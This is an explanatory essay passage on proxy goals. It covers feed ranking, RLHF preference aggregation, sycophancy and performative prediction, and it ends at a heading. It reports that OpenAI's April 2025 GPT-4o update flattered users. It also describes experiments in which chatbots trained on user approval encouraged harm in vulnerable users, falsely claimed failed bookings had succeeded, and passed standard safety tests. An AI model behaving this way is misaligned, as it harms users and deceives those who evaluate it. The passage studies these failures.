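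Facebook did make other corrections. It lowered the weight of the "angry" reaction from an initial 5 points to 1.5, and in 2020 it planned to cut it to zero. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage. A spokeswoman told CNN that the company had run three tests of the new scale on some users before launch and had kept updating it.

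The same weights also suited some countries better than others. In April 2018 Facebook found that relying on them was reducing daily use among Android owners in India, and by the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it added more video to the mix. People in Myanmar regard a "haha" reaction to a serious post as an insult, but in late 2019 it still gave a post as many points as any other reaction.

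### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, and stated preferences, which are what people say they want. Engagement ranking relies on revealed preferences. Milli and colleagues audited Twitter to test whether engagement ranking also satisfies stated preferences, and they registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

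The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, covering the page so that the person could not read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw the two lists mixed in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

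Comparing the ranked tweets with the chronological list is a stronger test than counting angry tweets, because someone who follows angry people might see a lot of anger in both. The table gives the average difference between the ranked and chronological tweets, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Ranked tweets compared with recent ones |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
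| Hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

If anger followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would mean that the average ranked tweet was angrier than about 68 per cent of the recent ones. The differences in what readers wanted were much smaller. The ranking did slightly better than a chronological list across all tweets, but worse for political tweets. A company that looked only at the average would conclude that its ranking satisfied people, and would miss that it did not for political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so users' behaviour appeared to favour it.

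Milli and colleagues then simulated another feed by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had rated. This selection contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness.

However, this feed had a drawback: it reduced partisanship almost entirely by removing tweets by people on the other political side. It reduced hostility by removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between this feed and Twitter's. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, hostile content fell sharply and readers did not see more from their own side.

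The simulation chose from only 20 tweets, half of them picked for engagement, so it may have had few polite tweets from political opponents to show. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats (56 per cent, against 43 per cent). The audit also captured only one moment. If users had already learned to write angrier tweets because the ranking rewarded them, the chronological list would contain those tweets too, and the comparison would understate the ranking's effect.

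### Comparing X feeds with people's values

Epstein and colleagues asked more broadly whether X's feed promotes posts that express what its users care about in life. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They measured each person's values on a psychological scale of 19 values developed by Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed.

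The researchers ranked 19 values by how strongly each person held them and by how common they were in posts from accounts that person followed, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings match, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. The average was 0.30, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The researchers then looked at which of those posts X was more likely to promote into the main "For You" feed, and found an average correlation of −0.15 between people's values and the values X promoted.

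The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second study, the figure was similar for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans. The ranking tended to promote posts about following rules, security and tradition, and to demote posts about caring and dependability. Participants believed the algorithm matched their values better than it did.

Replies may explain part of this. The posts people liked or reposted usually fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, and those that Democrats replied to went slightly against their values on average. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of recorded engagement, but X gives them a large weight. Somebody who argues with a post may therefore receive more posts like it, and argue with those too. Engagement across the platform also matched Republicans' values better than Democrats', so each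 group's feed may partly reflect how the other group behaves.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The researchers could match only 961 actions, by 149 people, to the values in a post. If 6.8 per cent of those actions were replies, the pattern is based on about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say a larger experiment is still needed to test the mechanism. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, a summary for the public, goes further and reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the paper's figures for likes and reposts suggest the opposite.

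A feed that doesn't match a user's values can also still be a good feed. A nurse who cares most about helping others may open X after work to read jokes. A feed full of posts about caring would match her values but not what she wanted that evening.

### Experiments that changed the ranking

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, by Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), reports two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, that re-ranked participants' own X feeds according to 19 values instead of engagement. The first experiment took each person's values from a questionnaire, and the second let participants set the controls for the values themselves. Participants could tell the new feed from the ordinary one without labels, although this became harder as they adjusted more values at once.

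The researchers compared 188 of these feeds with X's ordering using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.06, so the two feeds put only about 53 per cent of pairs of posts in the same order, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The two objectives therefore produce almost unrelated orderings, but the experiments were not designed to show which feed leaves people better off after months of use.

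*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2024) describes a different experiment, which changed one feature of people's X feeds for ten days and measured the effect on them. Some participants saw fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, and others saw more. Such posts made up about a tenth of the average feed. In total, 1,256 people completed the study.

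Feelings towards political opponents shifted by more than two points on a scale from 0 to 100, about as much as they normally change in three years, according to The News Minute's *A few weeks of X's algorithm can make you more right-wing*. Milli and colleagues note that showing people fewer hostile posts did not reduce how much they liked and shared. So, at least over ten days, a company could have removed some hostility without losing the engagement it was trying to raise.

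### Evidence in favour of engagement ranking

In September 2026 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told an Australian press briefing that engagement can fall by as much as 50 per cent when people switch to a chronological feed, and that satisfaction scores also drop sharply. Australia was consulting on a law that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off. Constantin (2026), in *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, points out that the law is meant to reduce time on the app.

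That accounts for Mosseri's engagement figure but not for the fall in satisfaction. Instagram had a commercial reason to oppose the law, and Constantin's report gives no satisfaction figures. Still, the claim that satisfaction fell is plausible, because a chronological feed favours whoever posts most, and Mosseri said that it fills up with companies, brands and publishers. Constantin accepts this point but adds that they post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for it.

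Mosseri's claim is also compatible with the audit of Twitter, where people slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. Engagement ranking can be better than no ranking and still be worse than ranking by a better proxy. A comparison with a chronological feed tests only whether engagement ranking is better than no ranking.

Researchers have also found that engagement ranking affects political attitudes less than critics expected. Costa, writing for Bocconi University, describes a study conducted with Facebook's parent company, Meta, during the 2020 American election, which found that turning off Facebook's algorithm had no measurable effect on users' political attitudes. Milli and colleagues note that the study measured attitudes between two weeks and three months after it began. They add that such an experiment cannot detect changes in what everybody posts. People with a chronological feed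 still read posts by authors who were competing for engagement in everyone else's feeds.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment, which randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as crime and immigration. Those who switched the other way showed no comparable change.

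The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching it off. This could also help explain the Facebook result, since that study took ranking away from people already used to it. But the experiment on X found no significant effect on party identity or on hostility between parties, according to La Nación's *Algoritmo de X (antes Twitter) promueve contenido conservador*. The University of St.Gallen suggests that these deep loyalties may take longer than a few weeks to shift. Even before Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter's researchers had reported in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) that its ranking favoured the mainstream right over the mainstream left in six of seven countries.

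Whether a feed changes users' opinions does not by itself show whether engagement is a good proxy for what they want. People can change their minds after reading posts they are glad to have seen, and a feed could waste an hour of somebody's day without affecting their politics at all.

### Why stated preference is a proxy too

One apparent solution is to ask people what they want. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham et al., 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 experts, including staff from seven large platforms. The participants agreed that many platforms survey users about individual posts, train models to predict the answers and use the predictions in their rankings. They also agreed that this can make people more likely to keep using a platform.

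The main technical difficulty is that people answer few surveys. In the example of the two posts, suppose the reader has a 60 per cent chance of saying that the post about buses was worth seeing, and a 20 per cent chance of saying so about the post on cyclists. With replies weighted at 27, the post on cyclists scores 1.00 higher. The predicted survey answer therefore needs a weight above 2.5 (1.00 divided by the difference of 0.4) for the post about buses to rank first again.

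A model with little data tends to make predictions close to the average, perhaps 45 and 35 per cent. The difference is then only 0.1, so the weight on survey answers has to exceed 10 to change the ranking. A company can therefore include survey answers in its formula while engagement still determines nearly all of the order. It also can't use a survey to find the right weight.

Survey results also depend on which question users are asked. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommending what people actually want with recommending what they would ideally want. People were more likely to choose the first kind of recommendation and enjoyed it more, but they felt better off after the second kind and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. Asking users about enjoyment would therefore favour the first kind, while asking whether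 their time was well spent would favour the second.

People may also give the answer that sounds best. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, by Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), tries to reduce this tendency by having each participant build a feed for an imaginary person. The 20 participants were Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with unreliable sources. The feeds they built were more reliable than one designed for engagement, and participants found them more satisfying.

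Choosing for somebody else makes it less embarrassing to admit a taste for gossip, but people may also choose for others things they would not read themselves. The study cannot show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues excluded the four people who did not have one. The researchers describe stated preferences as proxies for what people would choose after careful thought.

Survey answers, like any other proxy, can become less reliable when a system optimises for them. Facebook based its 2018 ranking weights partly on a survey of 69,000 people about what they found meaningful. They were describing interactions from before publishers and political parties had any reason to provoke five-word comments. If a feed ranked posts by predicted survey answers, publishers would have the same reason to learn what gets good answers, such as a sober headline on a worthless article.

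Even an honest, considered answer covers only what one reader wants from their own feed. In Milli and colleagues' simulation, readers removed attacks on their own side but kept attacks on the other side, and the people under attack had no say in that ranking.

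## What happens when one chatbot is trained on everybody's approval?

Chatbot companies also use people's reactions as a proxy for what people want. But while a feed only chooses among existing posts, a chatbot can learn to write whatever people approve of, and one set of ratings may shape the answers everybody gets.

### How ratings become one score

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a language model that can already produce fluent text. Raters, often paid, read a request with two possible answers and choose the better one. The company collects many of these choices.

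The company then uses the choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. Under the usual rule, the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores predicts how often raters will choose the higher-scoring answer. Equal scores predict an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that raters will choose the higher-scoring answer 73 per cent of the time, and a gap of 3 predicts 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

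Finally, the chatbot answers many requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot fairly close to its original behaviour. The company wants to serve its users well, but training optimises for the reward model's score, which only estimates what raters approve of.

One reward model has to fit everybody's choices. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) that this treats the choices as if they came from one person with slightly erratic judgement. When raters really disagree, the scores describe a "mythical" user who may resemble none of them.

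### Training as a vote

Fitting one reward model to people who disagree amounts to holding a vote. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) proves that the standard method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above another option. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) notes that developers end up using this rule even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

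*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two prefer red to green and green to blue. The other three prefer blue to red and red to green.

| | Wins against red | Wins against blue | Wins against green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

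Red wins seven contests and blue wins six, although three of the five people prefer blue to everything else. The reward model ranks red above blue because its best-fitting scores reproduce each colour's total number of wins, not the result of each contest. It predicts that people will choose red over blue 58 per cent of the time, but they do so only 40 per cent of the time.

If nobody had asked about green, blue would have beaten red by 3 to 2. Red overtakes blue only because all five people prefer red to green, while two of them prefer green to blue. A chatbot's preference between two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the raters saw.

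However, two people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last. If those two detest blue and the other three only slightly prefer it to red, red may be better for the group. We cannot tell from the rankings alone, because they do not measure how strongly each person feels.

### Why strong preferences count for less

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this problem with students who ask a chatbot about paying for college. A minority have low incomes and care a great deal about Pell Grants, which the American government gives to students who need financial help. The reward model gives too little weight to their preference, because each rater records one choice, whether they badly need an answer or only mildly prefer it.

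*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) analyses a similar case. Suppose an answer leaves 70 per cent of people better off by 1 unit each than the alternative would, and the other 30 per cent worse off by 10 each. On average, people are worse off by 2.3. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the first group chooses the answer 73 per cent of the time and the second almost never does, so the answer wins 51 per cent of all comparisons and gets the higher score. If the second group were worse off by 1,000 each instead of 10, the score would hardly change.

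The proposed fix trains the reward model on the comparisons to predict only which answer most people choose, not the size of the majority. In simulations with artificial raters modelled on real people, this reduced the share of cases in which the reward model disagreed with the population's true average preference from 12 to 8 per cent. But the proof that the fix works assumes that people's preferences are spread evenly on both sides of the average. In the example above they are not, and the answer would still win because 51 per cent of people choose it.

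### How much can the average user lose?

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage with a ratio called distortion. In their model, each user places a value between 0 and 1 on every possible answer. Distortion is the highest average value any chatbot could give users, divided by the average value the trained chatbot gives them, calculated for the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users might get only half the achievable average value.

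The result depends on β (beta), which measures how reliably people choose the answer that is worth more to them. If one answer is worth 1 to a user and the other 0, the user picks the better one 73 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 99.3 per cent of the time when β is 5. More reliable choices make the problem worse, because people reveal how strong their preferences are when they hesitate over small differences but not large ones. This information is lost if they pick the better answer every time.

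If each user makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5 or 5 when β is 10. The table compares these limits with what two training methods achieve, given unlimited data. The last column adds the usual requirement that the chatbot stay close to its original behaviour.

| | Free to change completely | Must stay close to the original |
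|---|---|---|
| Best possible guarantee | (½ + o(1))β | (½ + o(1))β |
| Nash learning | (½ + o(1))β | (½ + o(1))β |
| Standard RLHF | Between (1 − o(1))β and O(β²) | At least e^Ω(β), and possibly unlimited |

The term o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as β grows, so the first entry approaches half of β. O(β²) means at most some constant times β squared. Ω(β) means at least some constant times β, and because it appears as a power of e (about 2.718), the distortion of standard RLHF can grow exponentially with β. The distortion has no upper bound if the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently.

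Nash learning from human feedback compares answers in pairs instead of giving each one a single score. Suppose two versions of a chatbot answer the same request and a randomly chosen person picks the better answer. The method looks for a version that no rival can beat more than half the time. In the example with five people it answers blue, because blue beats each of the other colours by 3 to 2. If three people's preferences form a cycle, so that red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, it gives each colour a third of the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend the method for these reasons, but in the five-person example the two people who like blue least would still get blue every time.

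The distortion figures describe the worst possible populations, not a typical company's users. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, found in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that the exponential result comes from a mismatch between the answers raters compare and those the chatbot tended to give before this training. An answer's Borda score depends on which answers it was compared with, so a score earned against one set can be misleading for another.

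Oko and colleagues analysed a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores. In a representative case, its distortion is roughly proportional to β times B. B limits how far the two sets of answers can differ, and is the highest possible logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequencies in the two sets. If no answer is more than 20 times as common in one set as in the other, B is about 3. When the two sets match, distortion is at most a constant times β, and no method can improve on this except by lowering the constant.

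In a summary for non-specialists, the team concludes that disagreement among users alone does not usually make RLHF fail. A company can keep the mismatch small by having raters compare answers from the model it is about to train. However, a result that is good for the average user can still be very bad for a minority.

### Different answers for different groups

A chatbot could give different groups different answers. If half of users value only one answer and the other half value only another, a chatbot that treats everybody alike can deliver at most half of the possible value. One with data on which group each user belongs to can deliver all of it. Many chatbots already store users' settings and facts from past conversations.

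*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) describes a way to train a single chatbot whose answers depend on the user's groups, using one comparison per user. The groups are listed in advance and may overlap, so one user can be a nurse, a parent and a Spanish speaker. The paper proves that, with enough data, every listed group gets the best guarantee that Gölz and colleagues had proved for the whole population. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite answer that the chatbot is free to give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

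Adding groups to the list requires little extra data, but serving small groups requires far more. A company needs about 100 times as many comparisons to serve a group that makes up 1 in 1,000 users as to serve one that makes up 1 in 10. Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning, so the group got about 93 per cent of the value of its own best option instead of 78 per cent.

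The guarantee covers only groups that somebody thought to list and that the chatbot can recognise. It does not protect a minority within a listed group. If what the chatbot knows about its users is unrelated to what they want, the proof shows that no method can beat the original limit.

Personalisation also cannot settle decisions that affect several people at once, such as who should receive a donated kidney. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company that knew each person's preferences would still have to choose a rule for combining them. The paper shows how to find the system that brings the most total benefit without harming any person or group by more than a set amount. The method assumes that everyone judges outcomes by the same features and differs only in how much weight they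 give each one.

All these methods aim to give people more of what they choose, so none of them would help if people approve of answers that are bad for them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Every few months, it released an update that combined many small changes staff had tested separately. The April 2025 update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that one change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons users can press after an answer. The signal seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

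The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI thinks that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal probably made the shift larger, because users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company also saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse. It called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures for how much each change contributed.

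OpenAI's checks before the launch mostly gave good results. The model did well on "offline" evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions to test such things as mathematics, coding and personality. The company also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of other users, and the small group seemed to like it. But the A/B test counted thumbs-up ratings, along with how much people used the model and which answers they preferred. OpenAI was therefore judging the update partly by the signal it had just trained the model to raise.

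Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but they did not test for it before launch. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because a few testers felt uneasy about it. It chose to launch, and later described this as "the wrong call".

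The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because everyone used the same model, the fault spread within two days, but OpenAI could also repair it quickly.

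OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of sycophancy in 106 language models, OpenAI's documentation for its next major model, GPT-5, describes a reward signal aimed specifically at sycophancy.

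An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much reliance on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The post also said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and that "a single default can't capture every preference". OpenAI planned to let users choose between several default personalities and to look for more democratic ways of deciding how ChatGPT behaves.

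The remark about defaults is true, but differences in taste do not explain this failure, since the users who tried the update appeared to like it. A choice of personalities helps users who find flattery irritating, but it does not help those who enjoy being told that a reckless plan is brilliant, because they may pick the most flattering personality.

### Why approval favours agreement

OpenAI's new signal strengthened an existing tendency. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that raters choose sycophantic answers over correct ones at significant rates. Optimisation can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the chatbot. Suppose a chatbot gives an agreeable answer half the time and an equally good but critical one the other half, and raters choose the agreeable one in 55 per cent of comparisons. The reward model then scores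 the agreeable answer 0.2 higher.

The trained chatbot gives the agreeable answer more often when the penalty for moving away from its original behaviour is weaker. With a penalty weight of 0.2, the share of agreeable answers rises from 50 to 73 per cent, and with a weight of 0.05 it rises to 98 per cent. A small bias that is always in the same direction is enough to cause this, without the rare, enormous errors behind the heavy-tail results described earlier.

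*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the same path, from biased comparisons to a biased reward model and then to a more agreeable chatbot. As a remedy, it proposes finding the chatbot that is closest to the fully trained one but agrees with users no more than the chatbot did before training. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues instead that no amount of preference data can remove the problem. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, but a developer can also add other reward signals, as OpenAI did.

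*AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) summarises a study of how sycophancy affects people, which Cheng, Jurafsky and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They gave 11 models descriptions of real situations in which people had asked for advice, and compared the answers with human ones. Humans approved of what the person had done 39 per cent of the time, and the models' approval rate was 49 percentage points higher on average. In about 2,000 cases from a Reddit forum where most commenters had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time.

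One of these writers found no bin in a park and left a bag of rubbish tied to a branch. 24 Chasa's *Проучване* reports that most people criticised this, but GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up. People who comment on such forums may be unusually harsh, and the researchers deliberately picked cases in which they had been. The comparison therefore shows how far the models differ from these commenters, but it doesn't show how often the models are wrong.

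An experiment with 2,405 people gives better evidence of harm. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot about a conflict, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make up. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75 to 50 per cent. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were keener to use it again, so a company that went by their approval would conclude that it had served them better. The company would get no feedback from the other people in these conflicts, who were less likely to receive an apology.

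### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Recent models do well on some older tests. In June 2026, *Narration-of-Thought* reported testing four models with questions that contained false premises and checking whether they retracted answers when the user objected. Nearly every failure rate was zero. But when one of the models answered ten requests for personal advice, it still often accepted the user's version of events. These samples are very small, but the results fit a broader pattern. According to Gubailovsky, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, Stanford researchers found that nearly half of language models' known weaknesses disappear, on average 16 months after they are first described, but that sycophancy has increased.

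In September 2026, *FIGS* (2026) reported tests of eight current models in longer conversations, scoring sycophancy and coldness towards the user separately. Sycophancy failure rates ranged from 26 per cent of conversations (Grok 4.6) to 64 per cent (Gemini 3.8 Flash), and five of the eight models failed in roughly half or more. Seven models were rarely cold, but Grok 4.6, the least sycophantic, failed on coldness 26 per cent of the time.

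An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in every model, but it also made every model colder.

| | Sycophancy, normal | Sycophancy, accuracy first | Coldness, normal | Coldness, accuracy first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 41.8% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 27.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 15.5% |

Developers can reduce sycophancy quickly, but a crude correction replaces it with another fault. Correcting in the opposite direction, by training models to be warm, "can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy", according to the title of a paper published in *Nature* in April 2026 and listed in *Pander Score* (2026).

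Users disagree about whether ChatGPT has improved. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, and it partly agreed. When the journalist claimed the opposite in a new conversation, it replied "Broadly, yes". Both answers added sensible qualifications, so a user who saw only one would have had little reason to suspect flattery.

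### When a few users are easier to exploit

Averages can also hide serious harm to a small number of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They started with a small, safety-trained model that behaved well in almost every test, then repeatedly collected ratings and retrained it until approval stopped rising.

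In one setting the chatbot acted as a therapist for people tempted by drugs, violence, theft and the like. Most of the simulated users gave good ratings to sound advice, but 2 per cent approved of answers that encouraged them to give in. The chatbot learned to use background information about each user to tell the two groups apart. It encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2 per cent and gave everyone else appropriate advice, even when the background information did not mention that the 2 per cent were gullible.

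The objective rewards a chatbot for encouraging 2 per cent of users and giving the other 98 per cent good advice, because each group would disapprove of being treated like the other. A company that inspected 100 random conversations would find about two bad ones, and the chatbot's average rating would be higher than before.

In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight or something similar, and the booking system failed. Users could not see whether a booking had gone through, and they gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim success. This did not depend on any user being especially gullible, because they all lacked the same information.

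Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety training data had little effect, even when it made up three-quarters of the total. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not reveal the problem. When 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the trained chatbot's scores were the same as before training. With the added safety data, the scores improved, but the harmful behaviour continued. The tests use general questions, few of which resemble a conversation with a vulnerable user.

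The experiments show that this can happen, but they don't show that it has happened in a real product. No real people took part, and the models were small and are now old. The researchers designed the settings so that harmful answers would earn approval, and they admit that one setting was unrealistic. Approval was the whole objective in these experiments, whereas OpenAI's thumbs-up signal was one of several.

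The results are still a warning about personalisation. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model that learns from paid raters usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A chatbot that remembers its users has the information to learn what works on each of them. The researchers compare the result to a backdoor, hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Here the trigger is a type of user, and nobody trained the behaviour in deliberately.

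### Similar answers from different chatbots

Users who distrust one chatbot can ask another, but this helps less if both give much the same answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 real requests that have no single right answer, such as requests for a slogan or a story. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, had each model answer every request 50 times, and measured how similar the answers were. On their scale, unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, and identical ones score 1.

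When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the same company gave the same nine-word answer.

Jiang and colleagues also asked 25 people to rate each answer in a large set. Reward models matched the human ratings less well when people's tastes differed, even among answers of similar overall quality. This would be expected if reward models learn a single standard of quality, but it does not prove that they make chatbots alike. The researchers say the cause of the similarity is unclear, and suggest that companies may use similar data or train on text that other chatbots wrote.

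*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the similarity figures need a better comparison. Two answers to the same request will share a topic, a format and many words even if their ideas differ. Between 20 and 32 per cent of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still had similarity scores above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests, and people might repeat each other too.

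In the original study's best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers seemed to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent of the answers mentioned a river, and the other comparisons included a pickpocket and a glacier. Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried.

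They found that rewording a request reliably produced more varied answers, so users can avoid some of the sameness without waiting for companies to retrain their models. Jiang and colleagues object that such remedies leave the work to the user. Someone who asks for a metaphor about time will probably be told that time is a river, and has no reason to reword the request without knowing that others were told the same.

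## How does a proxy goal become hard to dislodge?

A poor proxy can persist because the people who rely on it have nothing to compare it with, just as a chatbot user who never sees other people's answers has no reason to suspect that they are all alike. It can also persist because the system changes the outcomes people use to judge it, or changes the people themselves. Beliefs can pass back and forth between a system and its users until the users are sure of them and the system states them with confidence. Organisations can also come to depend on a measure for their income. These causes can operate together, but the evidence for them is very uneven.

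### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments then make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Organisations usually retrain a model on newer data when outcomes drift away from its predictions, and Perdomo and colleagues analyse what happens when this is done repeatedly.

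They illustrate this with a biased coin, but the same formula can describe a bank with two equally large groups of borrowers. If the bank charges everyone the same rate, 14 per cent of the riskier group default and 6 per cent of the safer group do. If it instead sets rates by each group's forecast default rate, a group's defaults rise by a quarter of a percentage point for every point its forecast is above the overall average of 10 per cent, and fall by a quarter of a point for every point below it.

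| Model in use | Forecast defaults (riskier, safer) | Actual defaults (riskier, safer) |
|---|---|---|
| None, same rate for all | 10%, 10% | 14%, 6% |
| First model | 14%, 6% | 15%, 5% |
| Second model | 15%, 5% | 15.25%, 4.75% |
| After many rounds | 15.3%, 4.7% | 15.3%, 4.7% |

Eventually, retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues call this a performatively stable point, meaning that no other model would predict better on the population this model has helped create. Forecasts now match defaults, so an auditor who compares the two will find no fault. Yet the forecasts cause 1.3 percentage points of the riskier group's 15.3% default rate.

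A bank that allowed for its own influence could achieve a slightly lower average squared error than the stable model by forecasting 18 and 2 per cent. These forecasts are exaggerated, but they push actual defaults to 16 and 4 per cent, and outcomes are easier to predict when the groups are further apart. Accuracy is itself a proxy here, and reducing the error this way leaves the riskier group worse off.

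Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if small changes to the model cause only small changes in the population, and if the measure of error is smooth and curves strongly enough. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. Under similar conditions, the stable point is close to the model with the smallest error. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) adds that a predictor can shape the data and still make predictions that no practical computation could tell apart from the true outcomes.

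These proofs show what can happen. Perdomo and colleagues also ran an experiment that started from real data, but they had to assume how people would respond to the model, so the experiment cannot show how much forecasts change outcomes in practice.

### Treatment withheld

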